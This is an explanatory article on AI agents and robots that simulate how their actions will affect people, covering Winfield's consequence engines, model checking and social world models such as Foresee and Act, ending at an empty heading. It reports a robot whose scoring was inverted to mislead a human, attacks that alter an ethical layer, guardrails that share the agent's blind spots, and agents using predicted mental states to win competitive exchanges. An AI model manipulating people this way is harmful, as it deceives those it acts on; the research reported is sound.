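# How AI Agents Simulate the Effects of Their Actions on People Before Acting

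## What simulating before acting means

An AI agent is a system that proposes, chooses and carries out actions. It simulates before acting when it uses a model to predict the result of an action, then decides whether to take that action in the world. This kind of model, called a world model, predicts what state follows when an agent takes a given action in a given state. *Business World Model* (2026) defines it as an internal model on which agents "dry run scenarios" before they settle on a course.

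Many actions of AI agents affect people, such as sending someone a message or moving a robot across a corridor where someone is standing. A social world model is a world model that also predicts what other people will believe, feel, say or do after the action. Social scientists also build simulated societies to study populations, but no agent uses the results to decide how to act. A simulated town can be useful if it is right on average, whereas an agent about to send a message needs to be right about the person who will read it.

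### The loop

The procedure has four steps. The agent proposes candidate actions, predicts what each would lead to, and evaluates those predictions. Then it chooses one action, revises one and tries again, or refrains from acting.

Suppose a clinic has cancelled tomorrow's appointment and asks an AI assistant to tell the patient. The assistant drafts a bare notice of cancellation and an apology that offers a slot next week. It predicts that the patient, who has already waited a long time, would take the bare notice to mean that the clinic has dropped her, and would not rebook. It predicts that the apology would relieve her, but that she may be unable to take another day off work at short notice. The assistant judges the second outcome better but still not good, so it adds the offer of an evening slot and runs the prediction again. If the patient had been due to hear a biopsy result at the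 appointment, the assistant might have predicted a bad outcome for every draft. In that case, it should send nothing and ask a nurse to call her.

Prediction and evaluation are separate tasks that are easily confused. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, separates them in its formal definitions. The goal and the decision rule use a world model's predictions but are not part of the model. A weather emulator, for example, can be a good world model with no planner attached. The same predictive ability can also serve different goals, including troubling ones. A model that can predict which message is least likely to distress the patient could also predict which is least likely to make her complain, and a clinic might prefer the second. Better prediction does not settle which of the two the assistant should look for.

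The predictions also have to differ between candidates, and in the right direction. A model that predicts a polite "thanks for letting me know" whatever the assistant writes might be right about most patients, since most people are polite to clinics, but it would be useless for choosing between drafts. It would lack what Chu and colleagues call intervention sensitivity, one of their conditions for a simulation that can support decisions over several steps. They also require that the simulated future stay usable as it gets longer and obey the rules of its domain. A model can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

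### Why not learn by trying

The assistant could find out what its messages do by sending them. Researchers call this exploration, which means taking unfamiliar actions to learn what they lead to, instead of repeating whatever has worked best so far. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), writing about the computer scientist John Holland, explain the trade-off through his "two-armed bandit". A gambler wants to win as much as possible from a slot machine with two arms, each of which pays out at an unknown rate. If he pulls only the arm that looks better, he may never discover that the other one is better, but every pull of the worse arm costs him money. Holland argued that pulls of the better-looking arm should grow slightly faster than an exponential function of the pulls given to the other, so the gambler tests the other arm more and more rarely.

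In the clinic, each time the agent tries the worse message, a patient receives it. Someone who gives up after a curt text and never rebooks may miss a diagnosis, and improving the wording later won't help her. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues consider the ethics of autonomous systems that experiment on their users urgent because the experiments affect services that large populations depend on, including transport and health care. Medicine has had rules for experiments on people since the Nuremberg Code of 1947. According to *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, social media and, increasingly, generative AI constantly experiment on people with no comparable institutional check.

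Simulation lets an agent try bad actions in a model, where they hurt nobody, but the model still has to learn from evidence. Bariach points out in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* that AI systems tend to lose rare cases first, and those are often the cases in which safety matters most. The model may well know least about the patient whom a clumsy message would harm most.

### Where the idea comes from

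The usual starting point is the psychologist Kenneth Craik's short book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which proposed that thinking works by translating outside events into symbols, working on the symbols, and translating the result back into expectations about events. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and pick the best before the situation arises. The model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was made of pulleys and levers, and it worked because it combined oscillations the way the tide does. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a small hull in a tank because that was cheaper than building ships to see how they behaved. As Craik warned, any working model is an analogy, so it is bound to break down somewhere.

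Control engineers and AI researchers arrived at similar ideas. *Business World Model* cites Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 planning system. The planning system described each action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes, then searched the resulting states for a route to the goal. People wrote such models by hand, and learned models came later. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits Ha and Schmidhuber with reviving the term "world model" in 2018 for neural networks that learn to simulate what follows an action.

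Holland wrote in 1992 that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of its actions "without actually committing itself to those actions" (quoted in Winfield, 2014, *Robots with Internal Models*). As Forrest and Mitchell describe it, Holland's model groups many states of the world into one class and holds rules for how one class leads to another. The classes start out coarse, such as "moving object", and the system learns from experience to split them into useful ones, such as "insect". The clinic's assistant might likewise begin with "patient" and only later learn to treat "patient whose appointment we have already cancelled once" as a separate class.

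In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) places look-ahead in an evolutionary series of creatures that generate and test options. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, which natural selection tests. Skinnerian creatures try actions one at a time and repeat what works, but an early error can kill them. Popperian creatures reject the worst options internally before acting. Dennett named them after Karl Popper, who remarked that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Winfield proposed building a Popperian robot with an onboard simulator that tests each possible next move.

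Dennett required the inner environment to carry enough information about the outer one that the actions it favours would, more often than not, succeed in the real world. That is good enough for a creature trying to survive, but it is a low bar for an agent that acts on other people. Dennett's creature also simulates to protect itself, so natural selection weeds out careless models. But when an assistant misjudges a message, the patient suffers the consequences, and the assistant will take them into account only if its designers include them in the evaluation step.

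### States, actions and rollouts

Researchers describe the loop using a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. The state is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what happens next. In the clinic, it includes the cancelled slot, how long the patient has waited, how worried she is and whether she has booked the day off. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here the booking record and whatever the patient has written, and the agent has to infer the rest. An action is what the agent does, and the counterpart is the real or simulated person who responds to it.

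The transition function is the rule that takes a state and an action and returns the next state:

ŝ(t+1) = Φ(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, a(t) is the action taken at that step, and Φ is the model's transition function. The hat on ŝ(t+1) marks it as a prediction of the next state. In practice, the agent has only an estimate of s(t), and many models return a range of possible next states with a probability for each. Ding and colleagues explain that the most direct way to learn Φ is to collect records of real transitions and adjust the model to minimize the squared difference between predicted and recorded next states.

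A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action, and it need not involve any simulation. Ding and colleagues, summarising a 2022 article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, give the example of someone who dodges an oncoming pedestrian by instinct. They contrast this with deliberate reasoning about what will happen in a room over the next ten minutes, which, unlike dodging, needs a world model.

To look further than one step, the agent feeds the predicted state back into Φ with a next action, and repeats. The resulting chain of simulated events is called a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is its horizon. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward up to the horizon. The choice of horizon can change whether an action looks good. The bare cancellation notice may look fine one step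 ahead, because the patient answers "ok", but several steps ahead she has not rebooked. Longer rollouts can also be less accurate, because each step builds on a predicted state and errors can grow.

### Why people are harder to model than objects

Craik's examples were bridges and tides, and an engineer can usually use known mechanics to find errors in a model of a bridge. Chu and colleagues note that predictions about software are even easier to check, because one can run the program and compare the results. A prediction of how a patient will reply to a message can't be checked against an equation or a program. The clinic sees only her reply to the message it sent, so it never learns how she would have answered the others.

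Predicting how an action will affect someone is hard partly because mental states are hidden. A project at the MIT Media Lab gives the example of a crisis-support agent that tries to lower a caller's anxiety and resistance and to build trust. The agent has to infer the caller's state from words and perhaps tone of voice. Two callers in quite different states can say the same sentence, and the same reply may calm one and alienate the other. The agent is therefore unsure of s(t), the caller's current state in the formula, before it predicts anything.

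People also respond to being predicted. Chu and colleagues call social transitions reflexive because people's beliefs about a situation are part of it and change it. For example, a patient who notices that the clinic sends its warmest apologies to those it expects to complain may start complaining, and the pattern the model learned last year then stops holding. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), large social systems are hard to model partly because people respond strategically to the model in this way, and partly because the systems keep changing.

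What people do depends partly on norms, their beliefs about what ought to happen, so a social world model has to track promises and obligations as well as likely behaviour. In the typical failures Chu and colleagues describe, a simulated character breaks a promise and nothing follows, or forgets an earlier commitment. If the clinic told the patient last month that it would not move her again, a prediction that ignores this will be too optimistic, however accurately the model reproduces how patients usually talk. People also disagree about norms, and different groups may want incompatible things from the same action.

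Because of these difficulties, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that social world models should serve as bounded decision aids with human oversight, and that nobody should use them for high-stakes decisions about individuals. The paper is mainly about physical systems, so this is a caution rather than a test result. Under that advice, the assistant could still use a simulation to work out the wording of a cancellation, but not to decide which patient loses her slot.

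### Three uses of a simulation

An agent can simulate at the moment of decision, as the clinic's assistant does. Having a particular person and situation to work from helps, but the agent has to finish before the reply is due. A wrong prediction at this point affects one action.

A developer can also use simulation earlier, during training. The agent practises in a simulated world or with a user simulator, which is a language model that plays a human user, and what it learns becomes part of its policy. When it later meets a real person, it may respond immediately, without looking ahead. This kind of practice is inexpensive and harms nobody, but a flaw in the simulator can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Bariach describes how agents may learn to exploit quirks that work only in the simulated physics. Similarly, a user simulator that rates responses too favourably would teach an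 agent that flattery works.

The remaining use of simulation is to check another system's actions. A predictive guardrail predicts the consequences of an action that an agent has proposed, then warns about the action or blocks it. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield says that his robot's simulator does not tell the robot what to do, only "what not to do". Recognising bad actions is a smaller job than finding the best one. The designers decide what counts as bad, which Winfield notes could mean unsafe, unethical or against a technical standard. A guardrail can err by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. If it relies on the same model as the agent it supervises, it will probably miss the same harms.

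## Robots that run a simulator of themselves and the people nearby

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and of whoever was moving nearby. The robot consulted the simulator twice a second as it drove. They call this system a consequence engine. The simulator was the kind developers ordinarily use to test control programs before loading them onto a machine. Earlier robots had simulated themselves and their surroundings to avoid unsafe moves, and Winfield and colleagues added a second agent who might come to harm.

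### One cycle of the engine

At the start of each cycle, a camera system sends the robot the position and heading of every robot in the arena. The robot's own infrared sensors handle only short-range obstacle avoidance. The engine then sets the simulator to match the current situation. Winfield and Blackmore (2021) write in *Experiments in Artificial Culture* that the simulator contains a model of the world, a model of the robot, and an exact copy of the robot's controller, the program that turns goals into movement. Because the controller is the same, the simulated robot should swerve around an obstacle much as the real one would. The researchers programmed the map of the arena in advance, so the robot cannot respond if someone changes the layout.

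The robot built by Winfield and colleagues chooses among 30 points to drive to, laid out in a six-by-five grid over a square metre of floor. For each point, the simulator plays out ten seconds in which the robot heads there and the other agent carries on as before. Computing speed limits the number and length of these simulations. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing yields 300 simulated seconds, enough for 30 runs of ten seconds each. The robot can travel at most a metre in ten seconds, so it looks only a very short way ahead. Even with these limits, the simulator needed more computing power than the robot had on board, so it ran on a laptop linked by WiFi.

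An evaluator then scores how dangerous each rollout is for each agent, and separate logic ranks the actions. After testing every action, the engine passes the ranking to the controller, which selects one. The engine runs beside the controller and can be switched off. The robot then still drives, but it no longer simulates its actions before taking them. Predictive guardrails for language-model agents use much the same arrangement.

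Winfield's Robohub article gives the engine the role of ruling out bad actions, and in the experiments it also steered the robot towards good ones. The scores came from potential functions, which give every point on the floor a value. One function drew the robot towards its goal. A second, stronger one switched on when the simulation showed another robot in danger, and raised the value of moves towards that robot. Winfield and colleagues considered the second function dispensable but found that it made the robot react much faster. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) use the term "proactivity" for the ability to suggest a different course of action, and note that most systems for ethical reasoning in machines only veto or rank what another program proposes. A system that only vetoes actions can produce a rescue only if a rescuing move is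 already among the candidates.

### The hole

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with an example. A robot and a human are both near a hole in the ground, and the human is walking towards it. The robot can turn left, go straight ahead, turn right or stand still. The evaluator scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
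|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine recommends the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it recommends the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4 and turns right, into her path. A robot that protected only itself, or one that was never allowed to collide with anything, would have stood still. Winfield and colleagues compare the rule to the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

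*How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) also describes the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. Turning right does have the lowest total, 8 against 10, 20 and 10 for the other actions, but adding the scores is a different rule from the two-branch rule. If the rescue would destroy the robot, turning right would score 10 for the robot and 4 for the human, a total of 14. Adding the scores would then favour standing still, whereas the two-branch rule would still send the robot to the rescue.

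The two-branch rule can also allow the robot to drive into the hole. Suppose the human is standing safely to the robot's right, so that her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because the scores differ, the second branch applies and returns all three actions that score 0, including the one that drives the robot into the hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) instead filters actions in order of priority, first keeping those that are best for humans and then, from those, keeping the ones that are best for the robot.

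The robot's choice also depends heavily on the score of 4 for a slow collision, which the researchers chose by hand. A slow collision might be far more dangerous for a frail person. If it scored 10, all four actions would be rated equally bad for her, the first branch would apply, and the robot would save itself.

### One human, then two

Winfield and colleagues ran the physical trials in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second wheeled robot stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles, but it could not detect the hole.

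When the robot with the engine was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When the proxy human was heading for the hole, the robot left its route in every run and drove into the proxy's path. The proxy's own obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, so the collision in the table never happened, and the robot went on to its goal.

The researchers then added a second proxy human, with both proxies facing the hole from the same distance. According to Winfield's account of the 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy in 16 of them, both in 3 and neither in 14. It made 22 of 66 possible rescues, though it had never failed when there was only one proxy to save. In the 14 runs where it saved neither, it had time to save one, but the videos showed it starting towards one proxy, turning towards the other, and arriving too late for either.

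This indecision comes from the way the engine restarts. Every half second it discards its last result and simulates again from the current positions. If the robot is heading for the first proxy when the simulation shows the second one falling in too, the two rescues have nearly equal value. A small difference in position or timing can then decide which one the robot chooses, and the next cycle may reverse that choice. Each rollout also assumes that the robot will continue its action for the full ten seconds, so the engine never predicts its own next change of target. As a result, a rescue can keep looking achievable until too little time is left to complete it.

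The successful runs were partly due to chance. The starting positions and times varied slightly between runs, so sometimes one proxy appeared to be in danger first and the robot was already heading toward it before the conflict arose. If it rescued that proxy quickly, it occasionally had time to rescue the second.

In their workshop slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) trace the problem to the robot's lack of lasting memory, but they reject the obvious fix of sticking to the first decision as "just as bad". A robot committed to one person would keep going even if that person turned away from the hole unaided. Restarting also clears away errors that would otherwise build up because the proxies do not travel in perfectly straight lines and real robots differ from simulated ones.

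The team left out a rule for choosing between the two proxies because they thought ethicists should write it. That is a good reason not to let engineers decide whose life matters more, but a weaker reason to let the robot dither. Choosing by coin toss and keeping to that choice for a few seconds would have favoured neither proxy and would probably have saved one in most of the 14 failures.

### The humanoid version

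Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, rebuilt the system on NAO robots, small humanoids that walk and talk. One robot had the engine, which they call an Ethical Layer, and another played the human. The arena held two tables, one of which the researchers designated dangerous. The layer ran about once a second and tested at most five actions: walking to either table, or to one of three points along the human's predicted path. It dropped any point the robot could not reach before the human.

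Testing so few actions saves time, but it shifts part of the ethical decision to the controller, which, as Dennis and Fisher observe, must propose suitable options before the layer can choose among them. If the controller leaves a rescue off the list, the robot will not attempt it, however good the scoring is.

To predict where the human was going, the robot compared the direction of the human's gaze with the direction of each table and took the closer match. It then extended the human's path in a straight line to that table and scored the human's safety by the final distance from danger:

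safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the human's predicted final position and the dangerous table. The score is about 0.08 at the table itself, 0.5 at a quarter of a metre and 0.92 at half a metre. If the score is 0.75 or lower, meaning the human ends up within about 36 centimetres of the table, it becomes the score for the whole action. Above 0.75, the engine scores the action by the robot's own safety, calculated with the same formula, and by whether the robot is following an order. Dennis and Fisher describe the scoring in both the wheeled and the humanoid robots as a weighted sum, but the humanoid version relies heavily on this threshold, which removes the robot's own interests from the score when the human is in danger.

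Vanderelst and Winfield tested four situations with the same code:

- With nobody at risk and no order, the robot abandoned a goal at the dangerous table and walked to the safe one.
- When the human ordered it to the dangerous table, it went.
- When the human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted, although this brought it closer to the danger than the human.
- When the human had also ordered it elsewhere, it intercepted first and carried out the order afterwards.

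These priorities follow Asimov's three laws, which put human safety above obedience and obedience above self-preservation. Vanderelst and Winfield used the laws to demonstrate the method but did not claim that the laws have special status.

The layer also guards against needless switching by enforcing the best action only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2. This did not stop the indecision. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports five trials in which a robot running the same code faced two humans in danger. In three of them, it set off towards one and then turned to the other. The margin filters out small differences between scores, but it doesn't account for the distance the robot has already covered towards one person.

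### People as moving points

All these robots assume, roughly, that a person will keep the same speed and direction until something gets in the way. Over a few seconds this can be good enough. Winfield compares it to walking around someone who is staring at a phone. In a test of this idea, one robot with an engine travelled along a corridor among five robots without one. With the engine, the robot took a slightly longer route, but the chance of another robot entering its safety zone fell to zero.

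The assumption that others will keep going straight can fail when they are predicting too. Winfield had two robots, each with its own engine, approach each other head-on. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the other, both turned into each other's path at once and shuffled about like two pedestrians on a pavement before getting by. Each engine had predicted that the other robot would go straight, but that robot was also trying to avoid a collision. Some robot planners consider several possible paths for each person. Winfield suggests having the robot run its whole engine from the other agent's position. That suits two identical robots, but a person does not share the robot's controller.

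In one variation, the robot calls out "danger!" If the human answers "ok, understood", the robot changes its model of that human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and no longer intervenes. This is a very simple form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. Even this simple form matters, because someone who knows about a hole may have good reason to walk towards it.

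Using robots in place of humans limits what these trials can show about people. In the humanoid version, the engine assumes that the human will stop within half a metre of the robot, and the researchers had programmed the robot playing the human to do that. This guaranteed that the prediction was right, so the trials tested whether the rescuing robot could act on it in time. The robot playing the human also walked at about 3 centimetres a second, while the rescuing robot walked at 8. A real pedestrian would walk faster than both, and might step around the rescuing robot and into the hole.

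Some harms do not show up in a simulation of movement. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home. A prediction of physical harm would favour stopping the person from smoking, but people are generally free to smoke at home. Dennis and Fisher would have the robot check that the person knows the risks and then not interfere. They doubt that simulation can establish risks to free will or to privacy within a family.

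### What model checking proved

Dennis and colleagues wanted stronger evidence than physical trials can give, so they used model checking, in which software explores every possible execution of a program and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. To make this feasible, they rewrote the engine and shrank the arena to a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step. At every step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

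Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay directly between the robot and a human. The first human never fell, but the second fell with probability 0.71875. They attributed this high probability to the robot's first move, which always took it to a far corner before it could tell that anyone was in danger. They did prove that if the robot's program registered a human in danger and a safe path to her, it never later registered that she had fallen in.

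They then tested the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. The software went through all 65,536 ways of assigning these outcomes to the actions. The engine only selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole when it predicted the same for all the other actions.

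This proof verifies the choice but doesn't test the predictions behind it. An engine that wrongly predicts a person will stop could satisfy the same proof and let her fall. The proof also doesn't check whether the priorities are in the right order. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), a paper on checking ethical decision models, describes a test of the priorities. Anderson and colleagues proposed comparing the action a machine prefers in a dilemma with the one an ethicist would choose.

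Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine considers one action at a time, so it cannot detect when an acceptable action now may leave only unethical ones later. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes a similar criticism of consequence engines in general, and proposes judging an agent by a running total of how far its behaviour departs from what is acceptable. Such a total could reveal a problem with a robot that blocks someone's way twenty times a day, even if it has a defensible reason each time.

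### Turning the scores around

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had the humanoid robots play a guessing game with two buttons. Only the robot with the engine knew which button was correct. Its partner, again a robot playing a human, headed for one. The first robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button, and its engine assumed the human would go to whichever button the robot pointed to. For each action, the engine gave each player a score that rose with that player's final distance from the wrong button.

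A single line of code then decided what to do with the two scores. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions:

- **Ethical:** use the human's score. The robot pointed out the correct button when the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise kept still.
- **Competitive:** use the robot's score. It went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did, and sometimes blocked the human's way.
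- **Aggressive:** use the human's score with a minus sign. It directed a human who was heading for the correct button to the wrong one, and did nothing for a human who was already making a mistake.

The predictions were equally good in all three versions. The aggressive robot relied as much as the helpful one on predicting that people would follow its advice.

Vanderelst and Winfield find this "hardly surprising", but they warn that a dishonest manufacturer could alter the scoring to exploit customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, and an attacker could change the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars. They suggest hard-coding the rules, encrypting them, or having the robot check them against a secure server and switch off its ethical layer if the check fails. They doubt that any of these measures would stop a determined attacker.

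Vanderelst and Winfield accept that attackers can also hack cars that have no ethical rules, but argue that turning such a car into a weapon takes more work, whereas an ethical layer concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules. Their experiment supports the point about concentration, but it did not test how hard it would be to break in. They had earlier recommended a separate ethical layer because people can inspect and verify it independently, but this separation also gives an attacker a small and obvious target.

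The result changed Winfield's mind. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he writes that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he now seriously doubts the wisdom of building ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. In July 2025 he wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and that he expected none for some years. On Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026), he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

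## Predicting how one person will react to a proposed action

Winfield's robots only had to predict where a person would be in the next ten seconds. An assistant that is about to send a message has to predict how the reader will react, which depends on what the reader knows, wants and feels. In *Social World Models* (2025, revised 2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues include these hidden facts in the state that their model predicts. They use language models both to describe the current situation and to forecast how an action would change it.

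### Two predictions

At each step, the social world model makes two predictions:

p(A⁻ⁱ(t) | S(t))

p(S(t+1) | S(t), A⁻ⁱ(t), aⁱ(t))

Here, i is the agent, aⁱ(t) is its action at step t, and A⁻ⁱ(t) stands for everyone else's actions at that step. S(t) is the social state, and the vertical bar means "given". The first line gives the probability of the other people's actions in the current state. The second gives the probability of the next state once everyone has acted.

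Zhou and colleagues assume that everyone acts at the same moment, without knowing what the others are doing, so the agent's own action does not appear in the first line. A patient therefore cannot answer a message in the same step that the assistant sends it. The message first changes the state, in which she has now read it and believes the clinic has dropped her. The model then predicts her reply from that new state, so if it is wrong about how she takes the message, it will probably be wrong about her reply too.

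Each person's observations include what they see and hear, as well as their own beliefs, goals, moral values and emotions. Actions can also be mental, such as recalling an event or changing one's mind.

Zhou and colleagues use the equations to work out what a social state has to contain. They then prompt a language model to write one plausible next state, rather than calculating the probabilities. Later work has compared this approach with predicting several possible reactions.

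### Turning a scene into a record

Stories and transcripts rarely spell out what each person believes, and many have a narrator who knows everything. Zhou and colleagues therefore convert them into a structured record called S³AP, short for Structured Social Simulation Analysis Protocol. For each step in a scene, the record gives the state of the environment and what each person observes and does. A tag marks observations that are a person's own mental states, which nobody else can see.

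Suppose Dana is in the clinic's waiting room when the receptionist tells her that the doctor is running an hour late. She goes outside to phone work. While she is out, the receptionist announces that the doctor has left for an emergency and will see nobody else today. Dana comes back and sits down. An S³AP record of the scene might look like this:

| Step | State before anyone acts | Dana's observations | Receptionist's observations | Actions |
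|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both are in the waiting room. The doctor is an hour late. | The waiting room. *Mental state: expects to see the doctor on time.* | Same as the state | Receptionist tells Dana about the delay. |
| 2 | Both are in the waiting room. | What the receptionist said. *Mental state: expects to see the doctor in an hour, worries about work.* | Same as the state | Dana goes outside. |
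| 3 | Dana is outside. The doctor has left. | The street. *Mental state: still expects to see the doctor.* | Same as the state | Receptionist makes the announcement. Dana phones work and comes back. |
| 4 | Both are in the waiting room. There are no more appointments today. | The waiting room. *Mental state: still expects to see the doctor.* | Dana is back. *Mental state: assumes she has heard.* | Dana sits down. |

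The record shows that Dana doesn't know her appointment is off, which readers can easily forget because they know it themselves. If the clinic's assistant now texted her "Would Thursday suit you instead?", she would have no idea what it meant. The record also contains guesses, because the language model that writes it has to infer things that aren't in the story, such as Dana's worry about work and the receptionist's assumption that she has heard.

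### Reading tests

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether these records help a language model understand a scene it is not part of. In the main test, OpenAI's o3 turned each story into a record without seeing the question about it. Another model then answered the question from the story, once with the record and once without it, reasoning step by step both times.

They used five sets of questions. ToMi and ParaToMi ask where a character thinks an object is after someone may have moved it. HiToM adds deception and beliefs about other people's beliefs. In FANToM, people leave a group conversation and rejoin it, so they miss parts of it, as Dana did. MMToM-QA asks about the goals and beliefs of someone searching for things at home. Seven models answered each set, and the record raised the score in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and question set.

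FANToM scores rose the most, by an average of 11.1 percentage points. ParaToMi scores rose by 6.6 points, ToMi scores by 5.2, MMToM-QA scores by 3.0 and HiToM scores by 2.2. The HiToM gain could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 5.4. Three of the five pairs that got worse were on HiToM.

The paper's headline figure of +51% on FANToM is a relative gain. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.415 without the record and 0.623 with it, a rise of about 21 percentage points, or roughly half of the original score. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly, so o1 went from getting about four conversations in ten right to about six in ten. A relative gain can look large when the starting score is low. The smaller o3-mini almost tripled its score, from 0.057 to 0.170, but still failed on about five in six conversations.

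The benefit seems to come from spelling out who knows what, since the format made little difference. On 100 ParaToMi questions, GPT-4o answered 85% correctly from the story alone, 88% with the record as structured data and 89% with the same content as a bulleted list. However, Zhou and colleagues also told the record-writing model about each test's conventions, for example that ToMi characters perceive everything in the room they are in, so some of the gain may come from those hints. All seven answering models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may have less to gain. On ToMi, o3 scored 0.998 from the story alone and 0.983 with the record.

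To find out where the method fails, Zhou and colleagues examined 64 ParaToMi questions that o1 got wrong while using records it had written itself. In 51 of them (79.7%), o1 had misread the scene when writing the record. Faulty reasoning from the record accounted for 7.8%, and the remaining 12.5% had no specified cause. An agent that misreads a scene will base its prediction on an inaccurate record. For example, if it wrongly records that Dana heard the announcement, it will predict that she understands the text about Thursday.

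Another way to estimate what someone believes or wants is to work backwards from what they do. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, LIRAS, that does this by assuming people act fairly efficiently towards their goals, given what they believe. It considers many possible combinations of beliefs and goals, and gives more weight to those that would make the observed actions likely. In one test, the system infers from a student's route around a campus which food truck the student wants and where the student thinks it is.

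LIRAS matched human judgements more closely than the language models that Ying and colleagues compared it with. But those judgements were guesses about a character's state of mind, made by people watching simple scenes, and onlookers can all make the same wrong guess. LIRAS also explains actions that someone has already taken, so on its own it cannot forecast how Dana would react to a text. At most, it could estimate Dana's current state of mind as a starting point for that forecast.

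### Foresee and Act

Zhou and colleagues call their method for choosing actions Foresee and Act. On each turn, it works as follows:

1. The agent drafts an action, such as the next thing to say.
2. A language model predicts the social state that would follow, including how the other person might interpret the action.
3. The agent's own language model receives the conversation so far, the draft and the predicted mental states, with an instruction to refine the draft so that the agent achieves its goal better.
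4. The agent carries out the refined action.

With this method, the clinic's assistant might draft the bare cancellation notice, predict that the patient would feel dropped, and add an apology and an evening slot. It would then send the new message without predicting her reaction to it. Winfield's consequence engine simulated 30 moves and scored each one, but Foresee and Act uses a single draft and has no separate scoring step. The assistant therefore judges whether the predicted outcome is good enough while rewriting the message, which makes that judgment harder to inspect.

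Zhou and colleagues tested the method in SOTOPIA, an environment in which language-model characters with private goals talk to each other. They ran 100 conversations from its harder subset, SOTOPIA-hard. The agent's partner was always GPT-4o, and an evaluator scored how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. Four models, o3, o1, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, served both as agents and as sources of predictions.

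Most pairings of agent and predictor did better than the same agent without predictions, by up to 18%, but some did about the same or worse. A model's performance as an agent did not reliably indicate how well it would do as a predictor. Without predictions, GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 as an agent and Llama 4 scored 4.52, but as predictors they were almost equal, at 6.34 and 6.36. As an agent, Llama 4 did not always benefit from predictions that helped other models.

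The 18% is the best result among many pairings, so it probably overstates the gain a designer should expect from any one pairing. Some of the gain may also come from the rewriting itself. The agents without a social world model could not revise their messages, and revision might improve a message even if the prediction behind it were useless.

Foresee and Act also looks only one step ahead, which limits computation and stops errors from accumulating. Chu and colleagues would call it a predictor, since they use "simulator" for systems that produce rollouts of several steps. A one-step forecast can miss later problems, as with the bare cancellation notice. Language models also seem to have trouble with longer social plans. In *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, Liang and Nakamura (2026) had models write one character's lines over five linked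 scenes to try to move another character towards a target state of mind. Ten models averaged 54.2% below human performance.

The SOTOPIA results show that predictions can help an agent deal with GPT-4o. They would apply to patients only if patients react in similar ways, which has not yet been tested with real people. Language models may well be easier than people for other language models to predict, since they are trained on much of the same text. The evaluator, also a language model, scored how the conversation turned out rather than whether the predicted reaction occurred, so an inaccurate prediction could raise the score if it led to a better message.

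A high score also does not mean the other person is better off. In Foresee and Act, the agent is instructed to use the predicted mental states to achieve its own goal. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 cooperative and 100 competitive conversations with o1 as the agent and o3 as the predictor. Predictions raised the scores in both, but more in the competitive ones, where one side's success is most likely to leave the other worse off.

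### Separating the act from its meaning

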